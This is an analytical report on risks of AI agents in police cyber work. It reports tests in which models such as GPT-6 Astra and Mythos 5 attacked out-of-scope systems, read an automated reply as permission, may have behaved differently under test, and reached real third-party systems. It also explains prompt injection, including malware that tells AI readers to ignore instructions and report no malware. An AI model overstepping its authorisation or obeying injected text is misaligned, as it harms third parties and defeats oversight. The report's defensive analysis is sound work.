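Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI gave it a security test in a simulated environment, and the model attacked software outside the test's scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs it completed a supply chain attack, which means getting harmful code into software that other people install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks were simulated and harmed no real systems.

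Help Net Security reported that AISI then gave the model stricter instructions, limiting the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Pasting a precisely worded warrant into an agent's instructions would therefore not be enough to keep the agent within the warrant's limits.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Police software should therefore block the action until a named officer has approved that exact command on that exact machine, rather than leave the model to interpret the answer.

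OpenAI's own testing ranked its two models the other way round. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be right. A police force that relied on either test alone could misjudge which model was safer.

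Other agents reached real systems. In late July, AISI ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with several models. It authorised them to attack a simulated network and named several systems as off limits. According to OpenAI's account, it also gave them live internet access to download tools, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could and could not use it. AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore apparently went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

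Some of this activity targeted real people and organisations. AISI discovered this only after its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Mobile Europe. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the ability to shut agents down is of little use until someone notices a problem. AISI accepted that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour, but the agents' initiative still surprised it (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

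According to Just Security, the Hugging Face intrusion earlier that month happened even though OpenAI had sealed off the test environment to keep its models from escaping. Alston & Bird (2026) called such an incident perhaps the clearest reported example of a fully autonomous AI intrusion into a third party's live systems, and warned companies that their own agents could expose them to similar legal risks. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

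In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security's report doesn't describe the agent's instructions, so the case is stronger evidence about the consequences of an intrusion than about whether the agent disobeyed. A head of government had to explain why a foreign company's agent had entered his government's system.

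### Do these tests apply to police?

In AISI's tests, OpenAI's models ran without their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. For many police tasks, that is a fair reason to dismiss the results. An agent that searches copies of the hospital's logs doesn't need to hack anything, so a police force can leave the filters on and cut off the agent's internet access.

Disruption, by contrast, can involve breaking into computers, which the filters are meant to stop. A police unit that wanted an agent to enter an offender's server would probably need a version with the filters loosened or removed. For that work, the tests without safeguards are closer to police use than tests of the public product would be. The filters also block only certain activity, and don't help a model identify which server the warrant covers.

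The percentages shouldn't be applied to policing. AISI built its simulation around earlier incidents to find out whether similar failures would recur, so 29.2 per cent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. AISI also considers it a major limitation that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. A model that recognises a simulation might overstep more often because nobody can get hurt, or less often because it is being tested. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

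Police could also impose limits that don't depend on the model, such as running the agent on a network that connects only to the addresses in the warrant and giving it a tool that can send only the approved command. AISI recommends sandboxing and monitoring too, but warns that these may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. The Hugging Face case is a reason to take that warning seriously and to use the simplest tool that can do the job, since a script that sends one command can't look for a way around its limits.

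### Private firms join in

American companies are not allowed to hack back at their attackers, but some may soon hack criminals for the government. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It creates a programme in which vetted firms can secretly enter foreign criminal groups' computers to collect information, or to disrupt or destroy those computers. One expert told CyberScoop that it was a "pretty big shift in U.S. cyber policy".

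The firms act on behalf of federal law enforcement, because the main hacking law exempts authorised police work but not private retaliation. A director from the Justice Department and another from the Department of Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Other agencies get a chance to object if a plan conflicts with their work, and the Justice Department must check whether an operation needs a judge's permission. If a firm finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

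The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, as Just Security pointed out, but its controls fit them badly. The directors approve a "package" before the operation starts. It can describe nearly everything a person at the firm will do, but an agent would choose many of its steps afterwards, so the directors would be approving a goal and some limits. The duty to stop also begins only when the firm discovers the mistake, and even AISI, which specialises in testing such agents, learned what its own had done only by investigating unusual data transfers.

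Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If an agent wipes the wrong server, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the firm that ran it, the investigator who supplied the address or the directors who approved the plan. Liability for the damage is a separate legal question, but the government can require each participating firm to post a bond of at least $1 million, forfeited if the firm breaks its contract. That sum might worry a small security company but would hardly matter to a large one. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) note in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the programme raises new questions for the firms that join.

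The firms can also propose targets, using information they receive through commercial agreements with other private organisations, such as banks. That gives them a business reason to find somebody to hack. They are supposed to target only criminals, but the White House tells officials to assume that a foreign group isn't part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Language models have often confused hacking groups in tests, so an agent could mistake a foreign government's hackers for an ordinary gang without anyone correcting the error before the attack.

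The memorandum gave the directors until 11 October 2026 to write detailed procedures. Part of the scheme is in a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), so outsiders can't fully judge the controls. Just Security proposes that officials test and certify any AI system before it joins the scheme, monitor it live and keep the means to shut it down. It also recommends tamper-proof logs, a narrower set of targets, heavier penalties and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. Live monitoring seems the most urgent of these, since logs and penalties are used only after the damage is done.

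The FBI's investigations could run into new problems as the programme begins, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A firm hired by a bank might want to destroy a server at once, while the FBI would prefer to watch it for another month.

### The case for faster disruption

Supporters of faster disruption can point to the attackers' speed. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, a free hacking tool that works with AI models. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. One compromise, affecting customers of a backup service, gave access to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. If police could cut off a server within an hour of finding it, they might spare most of those organisations. Delay also harms victims,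 because an infected computer stays open to its intruder for every week officials spend preparing.

But an agent might not remove the delay. Infected computers could receive the PlugX command as soon as the FBI was ready to send it, and sending it was easy. The hard parts were finding the command, testing it and agreeing a plan with the French. Russian intelligence had been running its router campaign since around 2024, two years before the FBI's operation, and sending commands faster would have done little to shorten that gap. Legal approval needn't take long, because federal judges can issue warrants by telephone or electronically.

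Warning the victims is often faster still. Brett Leatherman of the FBI told Cybersecurity Dive that the bureau's approach is now to "share until it hurts". He asks his staff to imagine the victim in the room, and to justify holding back a warning for the sake of an operation. A warned company can disconnect its own machines within minutes, without a warrant, and knows which ones it must keep running. A warning doesn't help owners who can't be found or who ignore it, and the FBI's PlugX cleanup was for those owners.

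The FBI's advice to companies would also suit its own operations. In a campaign launched on 30 November 2026, it told them to decide in advance who can act in an emergency, limit what AI tools can do and require human approval for important decisions, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. In the Harrow Valley case, an agent could prepare the list of 400 target machines and test the command overnight. An investigator could then release a fixed script to ten machines whose owners had agreed to report any trouble, wait an hour, and send it to the other 390 the same morning.

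## How could suspects deceive these tools, and how could officials misuse them?

The agents tested in 2026 attacked the wrong systems without anyone asking them to. A suspect also has good reason to mislead an agent that is investigating him, and he wrote much of the material it reads. The first known attempt to do this through malware failed, but an expert at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can rule such attacks out. Officials can also do harm by using an agent on the wrong people, even if nobody has deceived it. In 2020 and 2021, the FBI improperly searched Americans' messages many times using far simpler software.

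### Why a model can mistake evidence for an instruction

When the analyst at Harrow Valley asks an agent to examine a file, the model receives one long text. It contains the developer's rules, the analyst's request and whatever the tools found in the file, which may include sentences the intruder wrote. In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it.

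Developers try to teach models to tell their real instructions from outside material by putting markers around that material and training the models to give the instructions priority. But a model only learns this behavior from examples, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will keep the two separate.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The intruder could add a comment to a script saying that hospital staff wrote it and that reports should leave it out. An analyst would find this suspicious, but a model might comply and call the script harmless, and the intruder would keep his access to the network. He could also write that the control server belongs to a rival gang, hoping the agent will repeat this as a finding.

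If the agent can open web pages, a suspect might even get hold of the case file. His text could ask the agent to visit an address on his server that includes the witnesses' names, and he would receive the names as soon as the agent requested the page. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

### The first malware written for an AI reader

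In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program that its author had named Skynet to VirusTotal, the public malware database. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a plain English message in the code that told any AI model reading it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and went on with the analysis. The researchers thought the passage was clumsily written, and the rest of the program looked unfinished. For example, it collected login keys from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen. The researchers could not tell whether the author was serious.

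Check Point's *AI Evasion* presents the sample as the first documented case of its kind and the start of a new category of threat. The company sells security products, so it benefits from interest in new threats. Its prediction that better attempts will follow is still plausible, because malware writers developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape sandboxes. Police can learn little from the failed test about how their own agents would fare, since it involved one crude passage and two models. Newer models may resist crude passages better but may also face more skilful ones.

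A malware author can also buy access to the same commercial models that police use, test his text on them and rewrite it until it works, so investigators may see only the final version. He can try many versions at once. Suppose a well-written passage fools an agent once in 100 attempts, and he leaves a differently worded passage on each of the hospital's 300 infected computers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

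The consequences depend on what else the agent can do. Check Point Research noted that some analysts already connect models to their disassemblers and let the models run commands on the analysts' computers. A passage that fools such an agent could make it run harmful commands as well as spoil its report.

### False tips and planted traces

A suspect can also deceive an agent with ordinary lies. An offender could use a language model to write 500 fake complaints a day, each with a different victim, bank and sum of money. A filter that looks for repeated wording would miss them. The triage tool that flagged 59,000 of a million reports a year produces about 162 flags a day, which take 13 or 14 hours of staff time to read at five minutes each. If it flagged all the fakes as well, the reading would take about 55 hours of staff time a day, and a real complaint from a hospital would have to wait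 behind hundreds of fake ones.

Framing somebody would take fewer fake complaints. If forty invented victims all name the student in Leeds, a triage agent will group their complaints into what looks like one strong case against him. To guard against this, the agent could count only complaints it can match to something the offender doesn't control, such as a bank's record of the payment. But a strict rule would lower the priority of genuine victims who have lost their paperwork, so the unit should use a match to raise a complaint's rank rather than discard complaints without one.

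Offenders have long planted evidence to incriminate others, as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware did. An agent gives them new places to plant it. It reads every comment and variable name in a program, including those that an experienced analyst would dismiss as bait. It may also search the web, so a gang could publish a blog post that links its control server to a rival and wait for an agent to find it. Mezzi and colleagues found that models mistake groups that a report merely mentions for the culprit, so the post wouldn't need to be very convincing.

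The agent should therefore record who could have written each item of evidence. The intruder wrote the ransomware and may have altered the logs on the dentists' server. He probably couldn't alter the exchange's sign-in records or the internet provider's customer list. If all the evidence pointing to the student comes from files the intruder controlled, the analyst should suspect that he planted it.

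### Can anyone prevent prompt injection?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database can't run what was typed in the box. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they process everything as one sequence of tokens. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

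This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a mathematical proof. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder, for instance by clearly marking outside material. But he warns against relying on blocking suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

Some developers put a second, smaller model in front of the agent to screen what it reads. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company's engineering blog, explains that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role play that the small model can't decode but the larger one can. A screening model as capable as the agent would catch more, but it would slow every request and raise the cost. Red Hat treats such filters as a safety net for known attacks.

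A low failure rate is less reassuring for police than for most users. A shop's chatbot deals mostly with honest customers, while an agent that analyses malware routinely reads files written by people who want to avoid prison. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Police can still use agents safely for many tasks if they assume that a suspect will sometimes fool one. In guidance from August 2026, summarised in SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC recommends running higher-risk agents in a sandbox and blocking all network connections except those on an approved list. Each agent should have its own identity and passwords that soon expire. At Harrow Valley, an agent in such a sandbox could read the text about the witnesses but couldn't visit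 the intruder's server. It would also have no names to leak if it held no case data beyond the sample.

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The ransomware's author has no right to search the FBI's complaints, so an agent that has just read his code should have no right to search them either.

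The rule would divide up the search that found the dentists, in which one agent both read the ransomware and searched the complaint database. One model would see only the analyst's request and write a list of steps. A second model, with no tools, would read the suspect's files and fill in a form with a space for an internet address. Ordinary software would check that the space contains only an internet address, then run the database search. The intruder could still supply a false address, but he couldn't add a step or ask for witnesses' names. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH with publishing, in 2025, one of the first major works on preventing harm through design in this way.

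An agent that must write its plan before it reads the evidence can't change direction when it finds something unexpected. That flexibility was the main reason for preferring an agent to a script. The Record reported that one proposed solution would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Police could accept that limit for work on suspects' files and allow agents more freedom on records that suspects can't write to, such as the exchange's logs.

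These limits don't stop a deceived agent from giving the analyst a wrong answer. To catch the error, she needs a second analysis that the same text can't influence. She could run the malware in a sandbox or use a conventional scanner, since neither follows instructions written in English. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because the same text would probably deceive it too. If the intruder's text deceives the agent in 10 per cent of cases and a scanner independently misses 20 per cent of such samples, both will fail in 2 per cent.

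Investigators should also watch for failed attempts at prompt injection. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of rejected tool calls can reveal an attack. If an agent analyzing ransomware tries to open the witness list, the software should block it and alert the analyst. The analyst should keep the passage that prompted the attempt, because it shows that the ransomware's author expected an AI system to read the code.

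### What cheap searches tempt an agency to do

Limits on officers' time have always protected people whom police had no particular reason to investigate. If an officer needed half an hour to compile a background profile, 19,000 profiles would take 9,500 hours, or more than five years of one person's work, so a supervisor would ask why they were necessary. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum users cost one to four dollars a profile, so 19,000 profiles would cost between $19,000 and $76,000, and they could be ready within days.

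More than two dozen advocacy groups made this argument in a November 2026 letter to Congress. They warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The groups were campaigning for tighter surveillance law, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

When searches are easy, police may also be tempted to use old data for new purposes. Bedfordshire Police seized about two dozen phones in their case against the cash-machine gang. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Guardian article, reported that the AI software also searched the messages for signs of other crimes. The software highlighted mentions of drugs and weapons, recognised pictures of cocaine and cannabis, and compared the messages with British law.

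There is a good case for this, since the phones belonged to suspects and a victim of one of those other crimes would want police to notice it. The force says detectives must check the software's conclusions, and that it doesn't currently use the results directly in court. These safeguards address accuracy but don't limit which questions officers may ask. The phones also contain messages from friends and relatives who weren't suspects, and an agent can search those just as easily.

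The FBI's copies of Harrow Valley's disks include patient records. Unless the software restricts those records to the original case, a drugs investigator could ask an AI agent a year later which patients had received unusually large opioid prescriptions. He could search thousands of patients for potential suspects with one typed sentence, without visiting the hospital or explaining himself to its lawyers.

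### How the FBI misused Section 702

The FBI's record with another large store of messages shows that officials do face such temptations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, notes that this also "incidentally" captures Americans' messages. FBI staff can then search, or "query", the collection for an American's name or email address.

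FBI staff who run a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, search no more widely than necessary, and have specific facts that make a useful result likely. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists queries from 2020 and 2021 that broke these rules. Staff searched for information about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

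The software made these abuses easy. It let one user run a long list of names as a "batch job" with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries. It also included the Section 702 collection in ordinary searches unless the user opted out, and some staff searched it without knowing. In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed the default so that users had to opt in, and the number of queries fell sharply.

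| Year | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures up to 2023 come from The Record, and the last two come from an FBI letter quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The surveillance court, which approves the programme each year, saw the new setting as the only apparent explanation for the first steep fall. Later rules on training, approval and written reasons probably contributed to the rest of the decline. An agent that chooses its own databases could bring the problem back, so police software should exclude the most sensitive databases unless an officer deliberately adds them.

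Compliance also improved. Justice Department lawyers judged that 9.4 per cent of the queries they reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard, compared with less than 1 per cent in the year after Congress tightened the law in April 2024. Of 9,089 queries about Americans in that year, 127 broke a rule of some kind. Among the queries that failed the legal standard, typing errors were the largest group, and only 18 were made without enough facts to justify them. The department's Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' findings rather than checking queries itself, and warned that one good year didn't prove a lasting change.

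### Searches that left no record

The count may also have missed some searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to tools that the FBI and other agencies used to filter messages they had already retrieved. The American Prospect (2026) drew on New York Times reporting and on Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours stricter limits. She explained that the tools let the FBI select people, including Americans, from lists of those in contact with foreign targets. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which quotes an article in WIRED, says analysts did this without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

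The court ordered changes to the tools but let collection continue. Its ruling stayed secret past the government's own September deadline for releasing it, so outsiders can't tell how many people the filters affected. Patel told Congress that the FBI's queries were "over 99 percent compliant" and that the bureau audits them twice. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that an audit of logged queries can't find searches that nobody logged, which could be true even if Patel's figure is accurate.

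An AI agent could create the same gap. An investigator could retrieve 10,000 messages with one approved query about a foreigner, load them into an agent's working memory, and then ask what a particular American wrote. The agent could answer without searching the database again, so the database log would show only the original lawful query. To record what happened, the agency has to log the investigator's questions to the agent too.

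The official figures leave other doubts unresolved. The FBI is allowed to search the collection for material that it must disclose to defendants, and such searches about Americans rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Goitein suspects misuse, though prosecutors may have become more diligent. Of all the FBI's queries about Americans, 28 per cent returned anything in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. Staff may be searching on weaker grounds, but a query that returns nothing isn't necessarily improper.

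Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection continues under a one-year approval the court gave in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That approval runs until 17 March 2027. The House had passed an extension to 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In late November, members of Congress were still arguing about whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

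The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant before they search for information about Americans. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court gave that idea some support in 2019 and a district judge followed in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected it. Getting a warrant would slow investigators who are trying to warn the victim of an intrusion. The 2024 warrant proposal exempted searches for known cybersecurity threat signatures. That exemption might have covered a search for the Harrow Valley ransomware's technical traces, but not a search for the hospital's donors.

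### Journalists, opponents and private grudges

The FBI treats queries about politicians, journalists and religious organisations as sensitive and requires senior approval for them. Staff labelled 1,075 of the 9,089 queries as sensitive, including some about other delicate matters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the previous deputy director, Paul Abbate, sometimes sent requests back or refused them because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can check how often requests are refused or whether a new deputy director is more lenient.

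This kind of approval can stop a junior employee who wants to look up a reporter, but it offers little protection if the agency's leaders want the search. In the past, leaders would have needed many analysts to investigate a large group of opponents, and one might have refused or told a journalist. With an agent, two or three people could do the work.

Individual officers may also have private reasons to search. An officer who wants to find his ex-wife could ask an agent for her new address, her car and the places she visits. He might hide the request by adding her name to a list of 200 witnesses. The agent would do all the searching without a colleague's knowledge that the two had been married.

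Some FBI staff have avoided the rules. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results of a query without writing a justification. The FBI referred another employee for investigation into whether they had deliberately avoided getting approval for queries about members of the media. These cases were exceptions. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases of improper queries and found negligence in six, including the false label. But the auditors found those cases in the FBI's records, and a careful abuser would try to make the records look innocent.

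### Limits set by AI companies

Police who use a commercial model must also accept its maker's terms. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because its terms prohibit some kinds of domestic surveillance. Officials complained that the terms were vague and that the company might be applying them selectively. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade "unauthorized" monitoring, which left more room for police acting under a warrant.

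The dispute spread to the military in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and threatened to treat the company as a supply chain risk.

The government's objection has merit, because voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance but have no say in a company's terms. An investigator also can't plan a case around a supplier who may withdraw halfway through. The companies can reply that the law often lags behind what their products can do. The filter tools were in use before the surveillance court objected to them, and a contract prohibiting such searches would have applied from the first day.

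These terms are a weak safeguard in practice. A company can enforce them only if it can see what its customer is doing, and police have good reasons to prevent that. Bedfordshire Police say Palantir has no access to their data, according to 24 Kanal. This protects victims' privacy, but it also means Palantir probably couldn't notice an improper search. If one supplier refuses a task, the FBI can use another company's model or run a freely downloadable one on its own computers.

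### When logs make misuse easier to catch

Police agencies can argue that software leaves a better record of its actions than people do. An officer who reads a paper file may leave no trace, while the software around an agent can record every tool call, its result and the name of the officer who gave the task. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that auditors often had to ask FBI staff about queries weeks or months old, and that staff couldn't always remember why they had run them. An agent's log could preserve the reason as the officer first typed it.

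The Section 702 reforms partly support this argument. Justice Department lawyers reviewed every query that FBI staff had labelled as being about an American, and the written reasons helped them judge whether each query was proper. But that review depended on correct labels. In separate checks on queries labelled as being about foreigners, the lawyers found 66 that were really about Americans. One employee working from outdated guidance had run 37 of them.

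Auditors also need the complete log and enough people to read it. The FBI's internal audit office didn't receive the logs of one of the two systems used for these queries until March 2025. The unit that audited national security work had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI also told the audit office's staff that the office would lose its separate status and its assistant director. AI agents would make the staff shortage worse, because a task that once took one query might take forty, and an auditor would have to follow all of them to understand the result.

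Heavy auditing can also discourage useful searches. Some FBI employees called losing access after a mistake "FISA jail", and witnesses feared that colleagues were avoiding searches that could have revealed a threat. Punishing officers for typing errors found in a log may deter careful officers more than dishonest ones. An agent could help by checking that the name in a search matches the one on the approval form before it runs the search.

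AI could undermine written reasons for searches more easily than any other part of the system. The surveillance court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu meant anything, so the FBI made its staff write one in their own words. An agent could write a different, plausible reason for searching each of 19,000 donors. FBI developers were already considering machine learning to help staff with the wording when the inspector general reviewed their work. Auditors should therefore see the officer's original request as well as the agent's reasons, because no number of plausible reasons would justify a request to profile everyone who gave money to a candidate.

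## Does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

The FBI, the Australian Federal Police and Bedfordshire Police all promise that a person will check what their AI produces. The Australian force went further in October 2026, promising to embed human judgement wherever "rights, freedoms, safety and public trust are at stake", according to APS AI Tracker. Reviewers catch some mistakes, but experiments show that they miss many, especially when the machine reports that nothing is wrong.

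### What a reviewer can find

"Human review" can mean approving an action, checking a conclusion against its sources or sampling finished work. Suppose an agent on the Harrow Valley case misreads a log's time zone and drafts a subpoena for the customer who had an internet address an hour before the intruder used it.

An investigator who approves the agent's actions would see the address, the time and a short reason for the request. She could stop a subpoena that went beyond the scope of the case, or one that should have been a request to the Dutch police for help. But this subpoena looks like a correct one, so she would probably sign it.

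An analyst who checks the conclusion against its sources would open the log, notice the time zone and correct the request. This takes longer, and it works only for evidence the agent has found. If the agent never searched for other accounts the intruder used, its report would give her no reason to look for them.

A supervisor who samples finished work would be too late to stop the subpoena, but after reading fifty old cases she might find the same mistake in six and have the software fixed. Sampling would also let her find complaints that an agent ranked too low.

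Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that audit code rely too much on other software, and it also summarises the research on automation bias in people. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the investigator did with the subpoena, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as the dentists' unread complaint.

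### Security analysts and an AI agent

The closest experiment to police cyber work is a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). It tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent, a second saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and a third received the emails in an order set by the agent without knowing that AI was involved.

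The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged, each with a plausible explanation. The analysts could check the agent's verdicts by opening screenshots, the email's text and safe copies of attachments.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed after seeing the verdict | Analysts working alone who reached the same verdict |
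|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 46 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 88 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 86 per cent | 65 per cent |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be chance, but those for "harmless" verdicts are too large for that. When the agent called an email harmless, analysts became less suspicious, which helped when the verdict was right and did harm when it was wrong. Its warnings had no such effect. Analysts spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails when they could see the verdicts, and Bono concludes that they weren't accepting the agent's warnings without checking them. They still accepted more than half of its false alarms, about as many as people got wrong without the agent's help.

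Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, so reading the emails would add little protection. His own figures suggest that reading them would catch more malicious emails. If an agent catches 80 per cent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, together they catch about 70 per cent. If analysts also read the emails the agent cleared, they would find just over half of the remaining 20 per cent, raising the total to about 81 per cent.

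A company may reasonably decide that catching the extra malicious emails isn't worth the time, since only about 12 per cent of the emails in Bono's sample were malicious. Analysts who used the agent also found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But a police unit that applied the same policy to complaints would leave some unread and miss victims its staff could have found.

The trial probably doesn't show exactly how large the effect is in ordinary work, because each analyst saw only one planted mistake of each kind. Bono had also told them that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time, so some of their trust was reasonable.

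Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 staff of security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. False alarms have long been these teams' main complaint, but as staff delegate more to language models, they worry more about missing attacks because everyone relied on the model. Most were happy to let a model write reports but not detect attacks or analyse incidents. They also felt that competition left them little choice about adopting the technology.

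### Learning when to trust the machine

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people become warier of an AI assistant that keeps getting things wrong only if somebody tells them the right answers. Across four experiments, people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and then answered those five again. Some models always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

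When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The researchers in the first experiment tested university students and chose questions that people tend to get wrong. An experienced analyst reading a familiar kind of log should be harder to mislead. But she may get even less feedback than the students did, because wrongly dismissed complaints are rarely discovered.

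People can also trust a machine too little. In Bono's trial, analysts overruled 12 per cent of the agent's correct warnings, so they let through malicious emails that the agent had caught. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which people made a guess, saw a language model's guess and could then change their own. Those given the model's guess without arguments ended up 69 per cent accurate, significantly less than the model alone. Those also given arguments were better at resisting the model when it was wrong.

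Police officers may trust a machine because it agrees with them. For *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed advice that matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. The researchers take this as evidence that police don't trust AI blindly. This also means that an officer who already suspects someone is a poor check on an agent that names the same person.

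There has been less research on people who make security decisions for the state. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US military academy at West Point, notes that there are few behavioural studies of automation bias in military settings. The Dutch experiment predates current AI agents, and its mock-up made recommendations rather than carrying out an investigation.

### The football match that never happened

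In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended barring visiting fans from a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The decision belonged to the city council, which took advice from a safety advisory group of officials, councillors and emergency services. On 16 October the group supported the ban. After public criticism, it asked the police for a written account of their evidence.

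In their report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police said that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Chief constable Craig Guildford told MPs in December that the claim came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that his force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Within a week he wrote to correct himself, because the force had established that somebody had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

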